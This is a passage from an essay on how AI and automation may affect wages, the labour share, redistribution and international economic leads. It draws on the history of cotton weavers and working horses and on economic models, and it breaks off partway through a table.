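Averages don't show what happened to particular trades. The cotton industry mechanised twice within fifty years, with opposite results for the same group of workers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) uses this history to argue that higher productivity raises wages only under certain conditions.

In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 machines had reduced this to 300. The cheap yarn still had to be woven, which people could do at home with little training, so many former spinners became weavers. For about twenty years handloom weavers did very well, reportedly earning 40 shillings for a four-day week. Then factories began to install power looms. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned 240 pence a week, about twice as much as a factory worker. By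 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence, a fifth less than a factory worker. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over several staples, but only 103 pounds around 1820.

The number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and was about the same in the early 1830s. Many stayed in the trade because they hated factory discipline, but there were also few factory jobs to move to, with only 11,000 in weaving in 1820. Spinning could not absorb them because it was already mechanized. By 1850 only about 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

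The power loom was probably not the only cause of the first part of this collapse. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, roughly one for every ninety handloom weavers, yet average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Anyone could take up handloom weaving, so it was bound to attract too many people after its best years. Power looms became much faster and far more common in the 1820s, and they made it impossible for weavers' pay to recover.

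Acemoglu and Johnson explain the contrast between the two machines by distinguishing average productivity, or output per worker, from marginal productivity, the output one more worker would add. If ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth and an eleventh would add ten more, an employer will pay up to the value of ten pieces to hire the eleventh. If a machine with one attendant makes 150 pieces and a second attendant would add nothing, output per worker has risen fifteenfold, but the employer has no reason to hire the second. For wages to rise, the machine has to increase the need for workers somewhere, either in a related trade, as spinning machines did in weaving, or in new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Johnson think such new work became common in Britain only after about 1850.

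They also argue that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, troops broke up the meeting by force, an event now called the Peterloo Massacre. The British evidence is weaker for this second condition than for the first, because Allen's figures show wages beginning to keep up with output from about 1840, a generation before most urban workmen got the vote in 1867.

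The American cotton fields are a clearer case of harm to workers. Between 1791 and 1821, the US cotton crop rose from 2 million to 182 million pounds, largely to supply British mills. Demand for field labour soared, but enslaved people did most of the work and their owners took the gains. The higher demand led to forced migration of enslaved workers across the South and a more intense form of slavery.

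Wages also leave out much of what people lost. Slides from the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work* give life expectancy at birth in the 1810s as 32.5 years in large English towns and 43.3 in the countryside. People who moved to a town for a higher factory wage could therefore still end up worse off.

Workers fared better in the age of electricity. New occupations such as telephone operator and machine technician appeared, and Kishtainy notes that wages rose with productivity for much of the twentieth century. Workers have fared less well in the computer age. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) reports that automation since 1980 has reduced the real wages of the workers it affected, and that neither slow technological change nor a population boom explains the decline.

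### Countries that fell behind

In the early 1700s Indian spinners had a reputation as the most productive in the world. British machines destroyed that advantage within a lifetime. Britain exported £0.8 million of cotton goods in 1784–86 and £18.7 million in 1814–16, when they made up 42% of its exports. The economic historian Paul Bairoch roughly estimated that the Indian subcontinent produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures in 1750 and less than 2% in 1900, while Britain's share rose from about 2% to over 18%. He also estimated that Indian manufacturing output fell per head, not only relative to Europe's. Indians who bought cloth gained from lower prices, but the spinners and weavers who lost their trade had no claim on British profits.

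Industrial powers also took what they wanted by force. Britain used steam gunboats against China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, then made China open ports and give up Hong Kong. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army that had come south by railway and river steamer killed more than 10,000 people and lost about 50. In the terms of the two-village example, industry had let one side raid with little risk to itself. But European conquest had begun earlier, as the East India Company won control of Bengal in 1757, twelve years before Watt's patent.

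Some countries did catch up, as one would expect if ideas can be copied freely. Japan opened its ports in the 1850s under threat from American warships and had become an industrial power by the early twentieth century. Western Europe closed much of its gap with the United States after the Second World War, and parts of East Asia followed. But access to knowledge was not enough. Crafts and Woltjer cite an estimate that communist rule reduced growth in eastern European countries by about 1.3 percentage points a year during the post-war boom. Between 1950 and 1973, that would have left them about a quarter poorer than they would otherwise have been. China and India did not achieve sustained rapid growth until the late twentieth century, a delay too long to call a rough transition.

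### Working horses

The horse is the gloomiest precedent for human workers. The number of working horses in England did not peak until 1901, at 3.25 million, according to a 2008 passage by the economic historian Gregory Clark, reproduced in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Railways and steam engines had taken over long-distance haulage and factory power, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled carts over short distances. The combustion engine then did these jobs too, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses remained at work. Clark notes that all of them could have kept their jobs at some wage, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

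Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* reproduces the agricultural census for Great Britain, which has lower totals, presumably because it left out most horses in towns, but shows the same rise and fall. The number of farm horses rose from about 940,000 in 1871 to 1.09 million in 1901, then fell to 784,000 by 1931. In 1900, someone who knew that the employment of horses had risen during a century of steam power could have wrongly concluded that it would keep rising. The handloom weavers had made a similar mistake about machines, based on twenty good years.

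Nothing in economics guarantees that wages will cover the cost of living. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

The comparison between horses and workers holds much less well once they earn less than they need to live on. An owner had no reason to keep a horse that earned less than its feed cost, or to breed another. People own things, so a person who needs £20 a week but can earn only £15 can take the other £5 from savings or a pension. People can also vote for governments that tax the owners of machines. And they can learn new kinds of work, which horses mostly could not, though this helps only while there is work that people do better than machines.

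Someone has to enforce these protections, and not everyone has had them. The handloom weavers had no vote and owned little except looms that were losing their value. Enslaved Americans could not legally own even their own labour. Stronger states often took the property of the peoples they conquered. A citizen with shares and a secure vote is in a very different position from the horses that engines replaced, but a poor person in a country that imports its AI may have no shares and no influence over the governments that could tax the profits.

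### Changes larger than electricity

Horses lost so heavily because engines replaced nearly everything they did. If AI does the same to people, electricity may be the wrong precedent. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI is beginning to become a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics gradually. But if AI replaced human labour in most domains, he would class it as a revolutionary technology. Its closest precedents would then be the Industrial Revolution as a whole and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

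Both changed economic life more than any single invention did. Crafts and Mills estimate that England's population could grow by only 0.4% a year without reducing real wages before 1760, and by 1.5% afterwards. Crafts thinks the essential change was a "new method of invention", which permanently sped up technical progress, and he suggests that AI could do something similar by making research more productive.

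Garfinkel's comparison is persuasive about the size of the change, but it doesn't help much in predicting who would gain. Farming greatly increased total output because the same land could feed far more people. Yet skeletons from many early farming settlements show that people there were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them, and it may have taken thousands of years for the typical farmer to live better. The Industrial Revolution raised living standards within about a century. Both changes also depended on huge numbers of human workers, whom the kind of AI Garfinkel describes would not need.

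### What a handful of cases can show

Three successes are limited evidence that the next major technology will also leave most people better off. If each technology had an 80% chance of doing so in the end, all three would succeed about half the time, since $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. If the chance were 95%, all three would succeed about 86% of the time. The record therefore favours 95% over 80% by less than two to one, and a one-in-five chance of failure would be very serious for a technology as powerful as advanced AI.

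Steam, electricity and computers are not three independent cases. Computers run on electricity, and most power stations still use steam to generate it. All three also spread through many of the same countries, under similar laws. Economists also chose these examples because they knew how they had turned out.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Automation can raise wages in a neighbouring trade, as spinning machines did, and rising productivity can ruin skilled workers for the rest of their lives, as it did with the power loom. A new machine can also replace workers who have spent a century alongside earlier ones, as happened to horses. But steam, electricity and computers all left a great deal of work that only people could do, so even many more cases like these could not establish what would happen to wages if no such work remained.

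## The view that AI will raise output while workers lose

A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide which numbers to multiply and what the answer means. Most machines of the past two centuries likewise took over some tasks and made people more useful at the rest. AGI would make the decisions too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes AI different from earlier technologies, because people who lost their jobs to it might not find more sophisticated work to move into. If robots also matched people at physical work, no employer would pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job.

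Competition from machines does not automatically lower wages, though. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), a survey of the theory, Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investors supply enough buildings and equipment for the larger workforce. If the newcomers have different skills, workers in some occupations lose, but existing workers' total pay must rise. These results assume that everything people work with can grow along with the workforce, an assumption that most of the pessimistic models drop.

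### More workers on the same land

A district has 100 people and 100 fields, and one machine can do exactly what one person does. The district's output is

$$\text{output} = (\text{people} + \text{machines})^{0.7} \times \text{land}^{0.3}$$

Employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output. That amount equals 70% of output divided by the total number of workers, human and machine. Landowners collect the other 30%. The table shows the effect of adding 900 machines, ignoring the cost of building and running them.

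| | People only | 900 machines, same land | 900 machines, ten times the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 501 | 1,000 |
| Wage | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| People's total pay | 70 | 35 | 70 |
| Income of machine owners | 0 | 316 | 630 |
| Income of landowners | 30 | 150 | 300 |

With ten times as many workers, output rises by a factor of $10^{0.7}$, or about 5.0. But each worker has a tenth as much land, so the wage halves, since $10^{-0.3} \approx 0.50$. People's income falls by 35, while the district's output rises by 401. A transfer of about 7% of the new output would restore their income.

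If the district could also clear ten times as much land, the wage would not fall. People's share of output would drop from 70% to 7% with or without the extra land, but their pay would fall only without it.

The example gives land a much larger role than it has today. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5% and see no appreciable rise. With a land share of 5% instead of 30%, the same 900 machines would multiply output by 8.9 and cut the wage by only 11%. If machines multiplied and nothing could substitute for land, landowners' share of income would rise, in the limit to nearly all of it. Other inputs could have the same effect. *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025) models an unspecified input that the economy cannot easily expand and whose share of national income grows as it becomes the bottleneck.

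Even a small role for land changes how growth affects pay. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, where land earns 5% of income, full automation raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold and the capital share from 33% to 95%. But wages stagnate, even if new technology improves people and machines at the same pace.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled an economy's gradual path from its present state to full automation. They treat human work as many small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to perform them. As computers improve, machines can do more complex tasks. Wages then depend on whether investors build machines quickly enough to keep up with the growing range of tasks they can do.

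A simplified version of the model has 100 people and a range of equally important tasks. At any task that machines can do, one machine matches one person. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so a shortage of any one task holds up the others. If machines can do a fraction $b$ of the tasks, then $K$ machines and $L$ people produce

$$Y = \frac{1}{b^2/K + (1-b)^2/L}$$

as long as there are enough machines to cover the tasks they can do. When there are too few, people do some of those tasks as well, and output is simply $K + L$.

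| Tasks machines can do | Output with 300 machines | Wage | Output with 900 machines | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 300 | 2.25 | 360 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 400 | 1.00 | 800 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 400 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| All | 400 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

With 300 machines, workers do best when machines can handle half the tasks. People then concentrate on the other half, and their wage more than doubles. Once machines can do three quarters of the tasks, people are no longer scarce, and the wage drops to what a machine earns. If investors have built 900 machines by then, the wage is 4.00 instead. But when machines can do every task, adding more of them doesn't raise the wage.

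Korinek and Suh simulated four paths for automation. If machines learn to do a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, some human work always remains, and wages rise indefinitely at about the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. On the fourth path, AI quickly takes over a large batch of work, such as office jobs, but the remaining tasks are much harder to automate. Wages again collapse, then recover once investment catches up. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, but would mean giving up a growing fraction of output.

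The initial rise in wages is a more reliable prediction than the final fall. In the table, the wage ends exactly where it was before any machines existed, but only because the example assumes that a person and a machine are equally productive. Trammell and Korinek point out that past data cannot show whether this assumption is right. Different assumptions about how much a person would produce after full automation fit that data equally well but imply different final wages.

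### Machines that draw capital away from workers

Workers can also lose because capital that used to equip them earns more on its own. Trammell and Korinek call technology that has this effect labour-depleting. Suppose 100 people have 100 units of equipment, and their output is the square root of people times equipment. They produce 100, half of which goes to wages. Then a new kind of robot can turn one unit of capital into one unit of output without human help. Owners convert equipment into robots until the remaining equipment earns as much as the robots do, which happens once they have converted 75 units. The robots produce 75 and the people, with only 25 units of equipment left, produce 50. Total output has risen by a quarter to 125, while total wages have halved to 25.

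Extra investment does not help these workers, because any new capital also goes into robots. Their wages recover only if people become more productive quickly enough. Caselli and Manning's reassuring result about average wages does not apply because it assumes a constant interest rate, and here the return on capital has permanently doubled.

In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues studied the effects of such machines over several generations and concluded that everyone could eventually be worse off. They divide workers into programmers and people who provide human services. Programmers write code that remains useful for years, so they earn well at first. As old code accumulates, demand for new code falls, and so does programmers' pay. Young people then save less, which leaves the economy with less capital later.

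A simple numerical example can reproduce the result. Each generation works when young, saves half its pay and lives on the savings in retirement. Without robots, savings double in value by retirement. Robots then halve the wage and double the return on capital, as in the last example.

| | Without robots | When robots arrive | One generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of the young | 100 | 50 | 50 |
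| Income of retirees | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Total output | 200 | 250 | 150 |

People who retire just as the robots arrive do very well. Later generations have half as much to spend when young and no more when old. Total output ends up a quarter lower than it was without robots, because workers on lower wages save less and the economy therefore has less capital.

A well-chosen transfer can prevent this. If retirees give 50 to the young in every generation, the young can again save 50. They spend as much as they would have without robots and keep 150 in retirement instead of 100, and output stays at 250. Benzell and colleagues likewise conclude that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the loss, but they warn that blunt measures, such as limiting intellectual property rights or restricting labour supply, can make it worse.

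Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, found much the same pattern in a one-sector economy, where better robots raise output for a while but can lower wages and consumption later. In a related model, Sachs and colleagues found that small improvements in robots can make people poorer in the long run, while large ones make them richer. Living standards might therefore fall before robots improve enough to raise them.

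The weak point of this argument is the example's assumption that all investment comes out of wages. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. If that continued, a shift of income towards owners of capital would increase investment, and output would keep growing. Workers could still lose, but there would be more than enough output to compensate them.

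### A model in which output itself falls

Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, describes a quicker way for better machines to reduce total output. In his model, one firm is the only employer and the only seller. Capital is fixed, and people refuse to work below a certain wage. The firm can combine its capital with workers or switch to an automated method that needs only capital.

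In round numbers close to Barkan's, the firm makes 100 units with its workers, pays them 46 and keeps 54. The automated method makes only 60 units from the same capital, but the firm pays no wages and keeps all 60. It therefore dismisses its workers, which raises its profit but cuts output by 40%, compared with the 30% fall Barkan gives for American output during the Great Depression. The economy hardly changes before the automated method reaches the critical level, so people would get little warning. Output returns to 100 only after that method has become another two thirds more productive.

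No tax and transfer system could fully make up for such a loss, because there would be less to share. Barkan suggests a government could instead require the firm to support the workers it dismisses. He expects the firm would then wait to automate until machines could match its old output.

Barkan stresses the lack of competition, but his result may not depend on it. Any firm that employs people forgoes the high returns its capital could earn in the automated method. By his numbers, a worker is then worth slightly less to any firm than the lowest wage people will accept, so a rival would not hire the dismissed workers either. The assumption that the stock of capital is fixed matters more, because investors would normally respond to higher profits by building more machines. Some of Barkan's own parameter values also produce no fall in output. Where output does fall, the drop exaggerates the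 harm if people refuse low wages because they prefer free time, but not if those wages are too low to live on. The model is a good reason not to treat higher output as guaranteed, but it gives only weak support for expecting a fall.

### Three scenarios for 2030

All these models are drastically simplified, and none was built to forecast particular years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues tried to connect the theory to measurable quantities in the United States in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the AI company Anthropic published through its research institute in September 2026.

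The method starts with the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI can affect and the share of that work in which people actually use it. It then accounts for how much AI raises productivity on each task, how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one, and how many new tasks appear for people. In this method, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of American workers. Workers who lose these jobs are unemployed while they look for others.

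In the middle scenario, for example, AI can affect 30% of tasks in 2030, people use it for 40% of that work, and it cuts costs there by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. Labour earns 60% of income, so productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly

$$0.60 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 \approx 3\%$$

Output rises by more than this because firms also invest in more capital. The table compares each scenario with the same year without AI.

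| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
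| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15.4% a year, yet workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI, because their share of income falls by about a quarter while output rises by about a third. Nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. Workers in cognitive occupations, such as accountants, lose 31% of their total pay through lower wages and fewer jobs, while other workers, such as electricians, gain a similar amount.

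Whether workers as a whole gain depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the return on capital. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI. If capital were available without limit at the usual return, the average wage would be 30.1% higher. How fast companies can build data centres and power stations could therefore determine whether the same AI raises or lowers pay.

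Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but the median answers in their August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults implied something close to the substantial scenario. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robots and stops at 2030, so even the extreme scenario is a weak test of the view that AI will replace people altogether. If robots could wire a house, for example, the results for electricians would be very different.

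### What compensation would cost

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that people worry too much about the labour share. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Tabarrok, 2026), he calculates how large a transfer would keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI. He assumes that without AI output per person would grow by 2% a year and labour would receive 60% of it. After ten years with growth rate $g$ and labour share $s$, the required transfer as a share of output is

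$$0.60 \times \left(\frac{1.02}{1 + g}\right)^{10} - s$$

If AI raises growth to 5%, the labour share can fall to about 45% before workers need any transfer. At 10% growth, it can fall to 28%. Tabarrok applies the calculation to three stylised views of AI.

| View | Annual growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few workers and adds little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
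| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI replaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

In the last row, labour receives less than a quarter of output, yet a transfer of about a twentieth of output would make up the loss. Similarly, multiplying the workforce in the land example by a thousand instead of ten would cut the wage by 87%, but a transfer of only half a percent of output would restore people's income. Compensation is hardest when AI displaces many workers without adding much to growth. Korinek and colleagues construct such a case, in which AI raises output by 7.2% and holding cognitive workers' income steady would take 84% of the gain.

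Tabarrok treats workers as one group, so he counts a raise for electricians as compensation for accountants. His method therefore shows almost no need for a transfer in the extreme scenario for 2030. But Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its old level would take about 9% of output, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, the American programmes for pensions and older people's health care. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off, so the scenario comfortably passes the compensation test. Korinek and colleagues add that transfers of this size in response to new technology have no precedent.

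Tabarrok answered them in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026). He extended their scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required any net transfer to labour as a whole. He also thinks the problem within the workforce would shrink over time, because a retiring accountant does not need to retrain as a nurse if a young person chooses nursing instead of accounting.

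He would also provide part of the compensation by taxing consumption instead of labour. If workers account for 45% of all consumption, each dollar moved from a tax on wages to a tax on spending leaves them 55 cents better off. Shifting taxes worth 5% of output would therefore give workers 2.75% of output without raising total tax revenue. People without jobs would still need direct payments, but Tabarrok notes that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of output in 2020, during a recession.

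The arithmetic is correct, and it refutes the common claim that a collapse in the labour share must cause mass poverty, but it does not show that anyone will pay. In Tabarrok's other historical example, Britain paid out roughly 5% of its annual output when it abolished slavery in most of its empire. The money went to the slaveowners, who had powerful friends in Parliament, and the people they had enslaved received none of it.

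### Whether anyone would have to pay

Employers today have to pay people to get work done, and governments depend on people's earnings for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of what citizens get from the state depends on the state needing them. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and military service. Even autocracies had to educate their workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. If AI produced most of the income and machines could fight wars, rulers would lose that reason to care whether people were healthy, educated or content.

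Firms would also have less reason to train staff or compete for them with good pay. Firms could use the money saved on wages to lobby against the taxes that would fund compensation for workers. Voters could object, but Kulveit and colleagues expect economic, political and cultural pressures to reinforce one another, and they write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

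The usual comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments get income from a resource instead of from taxing their people's work. Many of these countries have served their citizens badly, a pattern known as the resource curse, and some writers now say AI would cause a similar "intelligence curse". Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a tax on AI use early, before they lose the incentive. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reasons that elites would have no motive to support a basic income once they no longer depended on ordinary people, a possibility he considers unlikely but catastrophic.

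The argument makes Tabarrok's cheap transfers look less secure. In the land example with a thousandfold workforce, compensation costs half a percent of output but makes up 87% of people's income. They would depend heavily on whoever controlled the payments, and they could not threaten to stop working.

However, the record of oil states is less gloomy than this argument requires. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout that period. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality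 was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway, a democracy long before it found oil, invests its oil revenue in a public fund and has some of the world's most generous public services. Resource income evidently lets rulers do without their people's work, but how they then treat their people varies widely.

Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet American governments spend about 9% of output on Social Security and Medicare, and politicians who propose cuts tend to lose support. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and working people support the programmes partly because they expect to use them. Voters who had lost their jobs to AI would have similar reasons to demand payment and would be a larger group. The comparison holds only while elections decide who governs, and pensioners have always made their claims on states that still depended on the rest of the population.

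AI also differs from oil in that a rival with enough chips can train another model, whereas oil earns high returns because nobody can make more of it cheaply. Competition could therefore pass much of the gain from AI on to buyers, as it did with earlier inventions, but people without wages would need some other income to buy much. The popular argument that companies would have to share the gains because they need customers is weak. In the land example, the owners of machines and land already receive 93% of output, and firms could make a good living by selling to them.

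People will probably still have votes and economic influence while AI replaces the first large groups of workers, which gives them time to secure claims that do not depend on later generosity. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, but the governor cut it by about half in 2016 to help close a budget gap. Shares that people own outright would be harder to take away than a payment that a legislature sets each year.

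## The view that an early lead in AI could become permanent

A government can compensate its workers by taxing whoever gains from AI, provided the gains arise where it can tax them. In a country that imports its AI, most of the gains may arise abroad. Its people then depend much more on their country catching up with the leader. Countries that have caught up in the past have usually done so by copying what the leader had invented. Some people think a leader in AI could advance too fast for others to catch up this way.

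The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in 2014. He wrote that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Most people who use the term imagine a military lead, but Tom Davidson suggests in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that a country might gain this advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

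### Outgrowing everyone else

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. AGI could change this by letting a country use its output to make more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would then produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy expanded, so whichever country was further along would grow faster.

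Davidson imagines two countries on the same path of accelerating growth, one with an economy 50% larger than the other's. At today's 3% growth, the larger country is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as growth accelerates, but economies grow more in each 14-year period, so the ratio between the two countries' economies increases.

| Time in which output doubles | Size of leader relative to follower |
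|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.5 |
| 14 years | 2 |
| 7 years | 4 |
| 2 years | 128 |

The follower in this example has done nothing wrong and is richer than ever, but it accounts for less than 1% of the two countries' combined output.

Countries that trade freely grow together, so whether a lead lasts depends more on the trading bloc than on any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if everyone else traded without it, they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the others without falling behind. Davidson thinks this is possible, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise would take the United States to just over 70%. But Britain's rise took four centuries, reached only 8% of world output and then reversed, which weakens the precedent. The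 United States and its allies, however, already produce more than half of world output between them.

No country makes everything it needs, and chip production in particular is spread across firms in many countries. Davidson supposes that cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third of its current level. Accepting that loss would make no sense today, but if output were doubling every few weeks, a leader bent on dominance could make it up in a couple of months.

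Davidson takes copying more seriously. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model by borrowing and improving on American training techniques, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to stop its firms from selling abroad, at great cost to them. AI also needs factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside the leading country. An American system might tell German workers how to build robots in a German factory, but Germany would then have the robots. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine a group of democracies doing this to shut out authoritarian states, or a small group doing it after a coup.

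How well copying works depends on whether the copiers have good AI too. Suppose engineers need 300 days to design a new motor and 200 days to copy an existing one, and AI then cuts the leader's design time to 3 days. Engineers without AI still need 200 days to copy a motor, and in that time the leader can design more than sixty new ones. Engineers with AI nearly as good as the leader's might need 2 days to copy one. The spread of the AI itself therefore matters more than the spread of its products.

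A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim a resource nobody can make more of, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country produced 90% of world output when it became practical to collect the rest, it might claim 90% of that energy, and rivals who later matched its technology would still be short of energy. This is the fixed factor again, on a much larger scale. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 60% of the energy. If not, a race into space would preserve an existing imbalance without making it worse.

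Davidson also considers whether a single company could make its lead permanent. It would need to own more than half of the world's physical capital, which he estimates at about $400 trillion in total, before rivals matched its AI. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and had a nine-month lead, its factories and robots would have to double every month. He originally thought this unlikely but later came to see it as somewhat more likely.

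### Two economies and the gap between them

Davidson relies mostly on examples. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled the same question with two economies, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower cannot catch up. This does not by itself let the leader control others, and a country could have it without Bostrom's kind of advantage.

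Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work a person can and that it stays under its operators' control. The gap in income per person is then

$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Income per person is $y$, capital per person is $\kappa$ and the quality of technology is $x$. Deployment, $z$, is the amount of labour per person, counting AI workers as labour. Capital's share of income, $\alpha$, is 0.3.

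For example, suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and its AI gives it three times as much labour per person. With equal capital, its income is $6^{0.7}$, or about 3.5, times the follower's. Capital is now more productive in the leading country, so investors there add more. When the leader has six times as much capital per person, its income is six times the follower's. Sytsma ran one version of the model in which this adjustment is immediate and another in which it takes years, and found that slow investment delays a runaway lead but does not prevent it.

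The gaps in technology and deployment feed each other. Once any initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, they change each year by

$$\text{change in } \Delta x = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z$$

$$\text{change in } \Delta z = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z$$

The two $\lambda$ terms are the rates at which a gap would grow or shrink on its own. They are normally negative, because followers copy technology and catch up in using it. A value of −0.2 means a gap closes by roughly a fifth a year. The term $\beta$ represents learning by doing, in which a country that runs more AI learns more about how to improve it. The term $\rho$ represents the effect of quality on use, as firms find more work for better AI.

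To see which side wins, hold the technology gap at 1 for a moment. The deployment gap settles where the push from better technology equals the pull of catch-up, at $\rho/|\lambda_z|$. Learning from that much extra deployment adds $\beta\rho/|\lambda_z|$ a year to the technology gap, while copying takes away $|\lambda_x|$. The lead therefore widens if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Scarce hardware changes the condition, because a country can learn only from the AI it actually has the chips to run. The leader can still get away by spending part of its extra income on more chips and data centres. If $\mu$ is the strength of that reinvestment and $\lambda_h$ is the rate at which a lead in hardware fades, the lead widens (with fast investment) when

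$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

Sytsma defines several scenarios by their parameter values. In the "scaling wall", leads fade by about a quarter a year and the feedbacks are weak. In the "development flywheel", leads fade almost as fast, but $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9. The "stable gap" scenario falls between these two. The table puts each scenario's values into the two conditions, with the push on the left and the pull on the right.

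| Scenario | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, lead closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, lead closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, lead widens | 0.01 < 0.015, lead closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, lead widens | 0.09 > 0.02, lead widens |

In the middle row, the lead would keep growing if chips were plentiful. A chip shortage is enough to make the gap shrink instead, but so slowly that about half of it would remain after thirty years.

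The flywheel has a much stronger effect. If the leader starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, and hardware is plentiful, the leader's income relative to the follower's changes as follows.

| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
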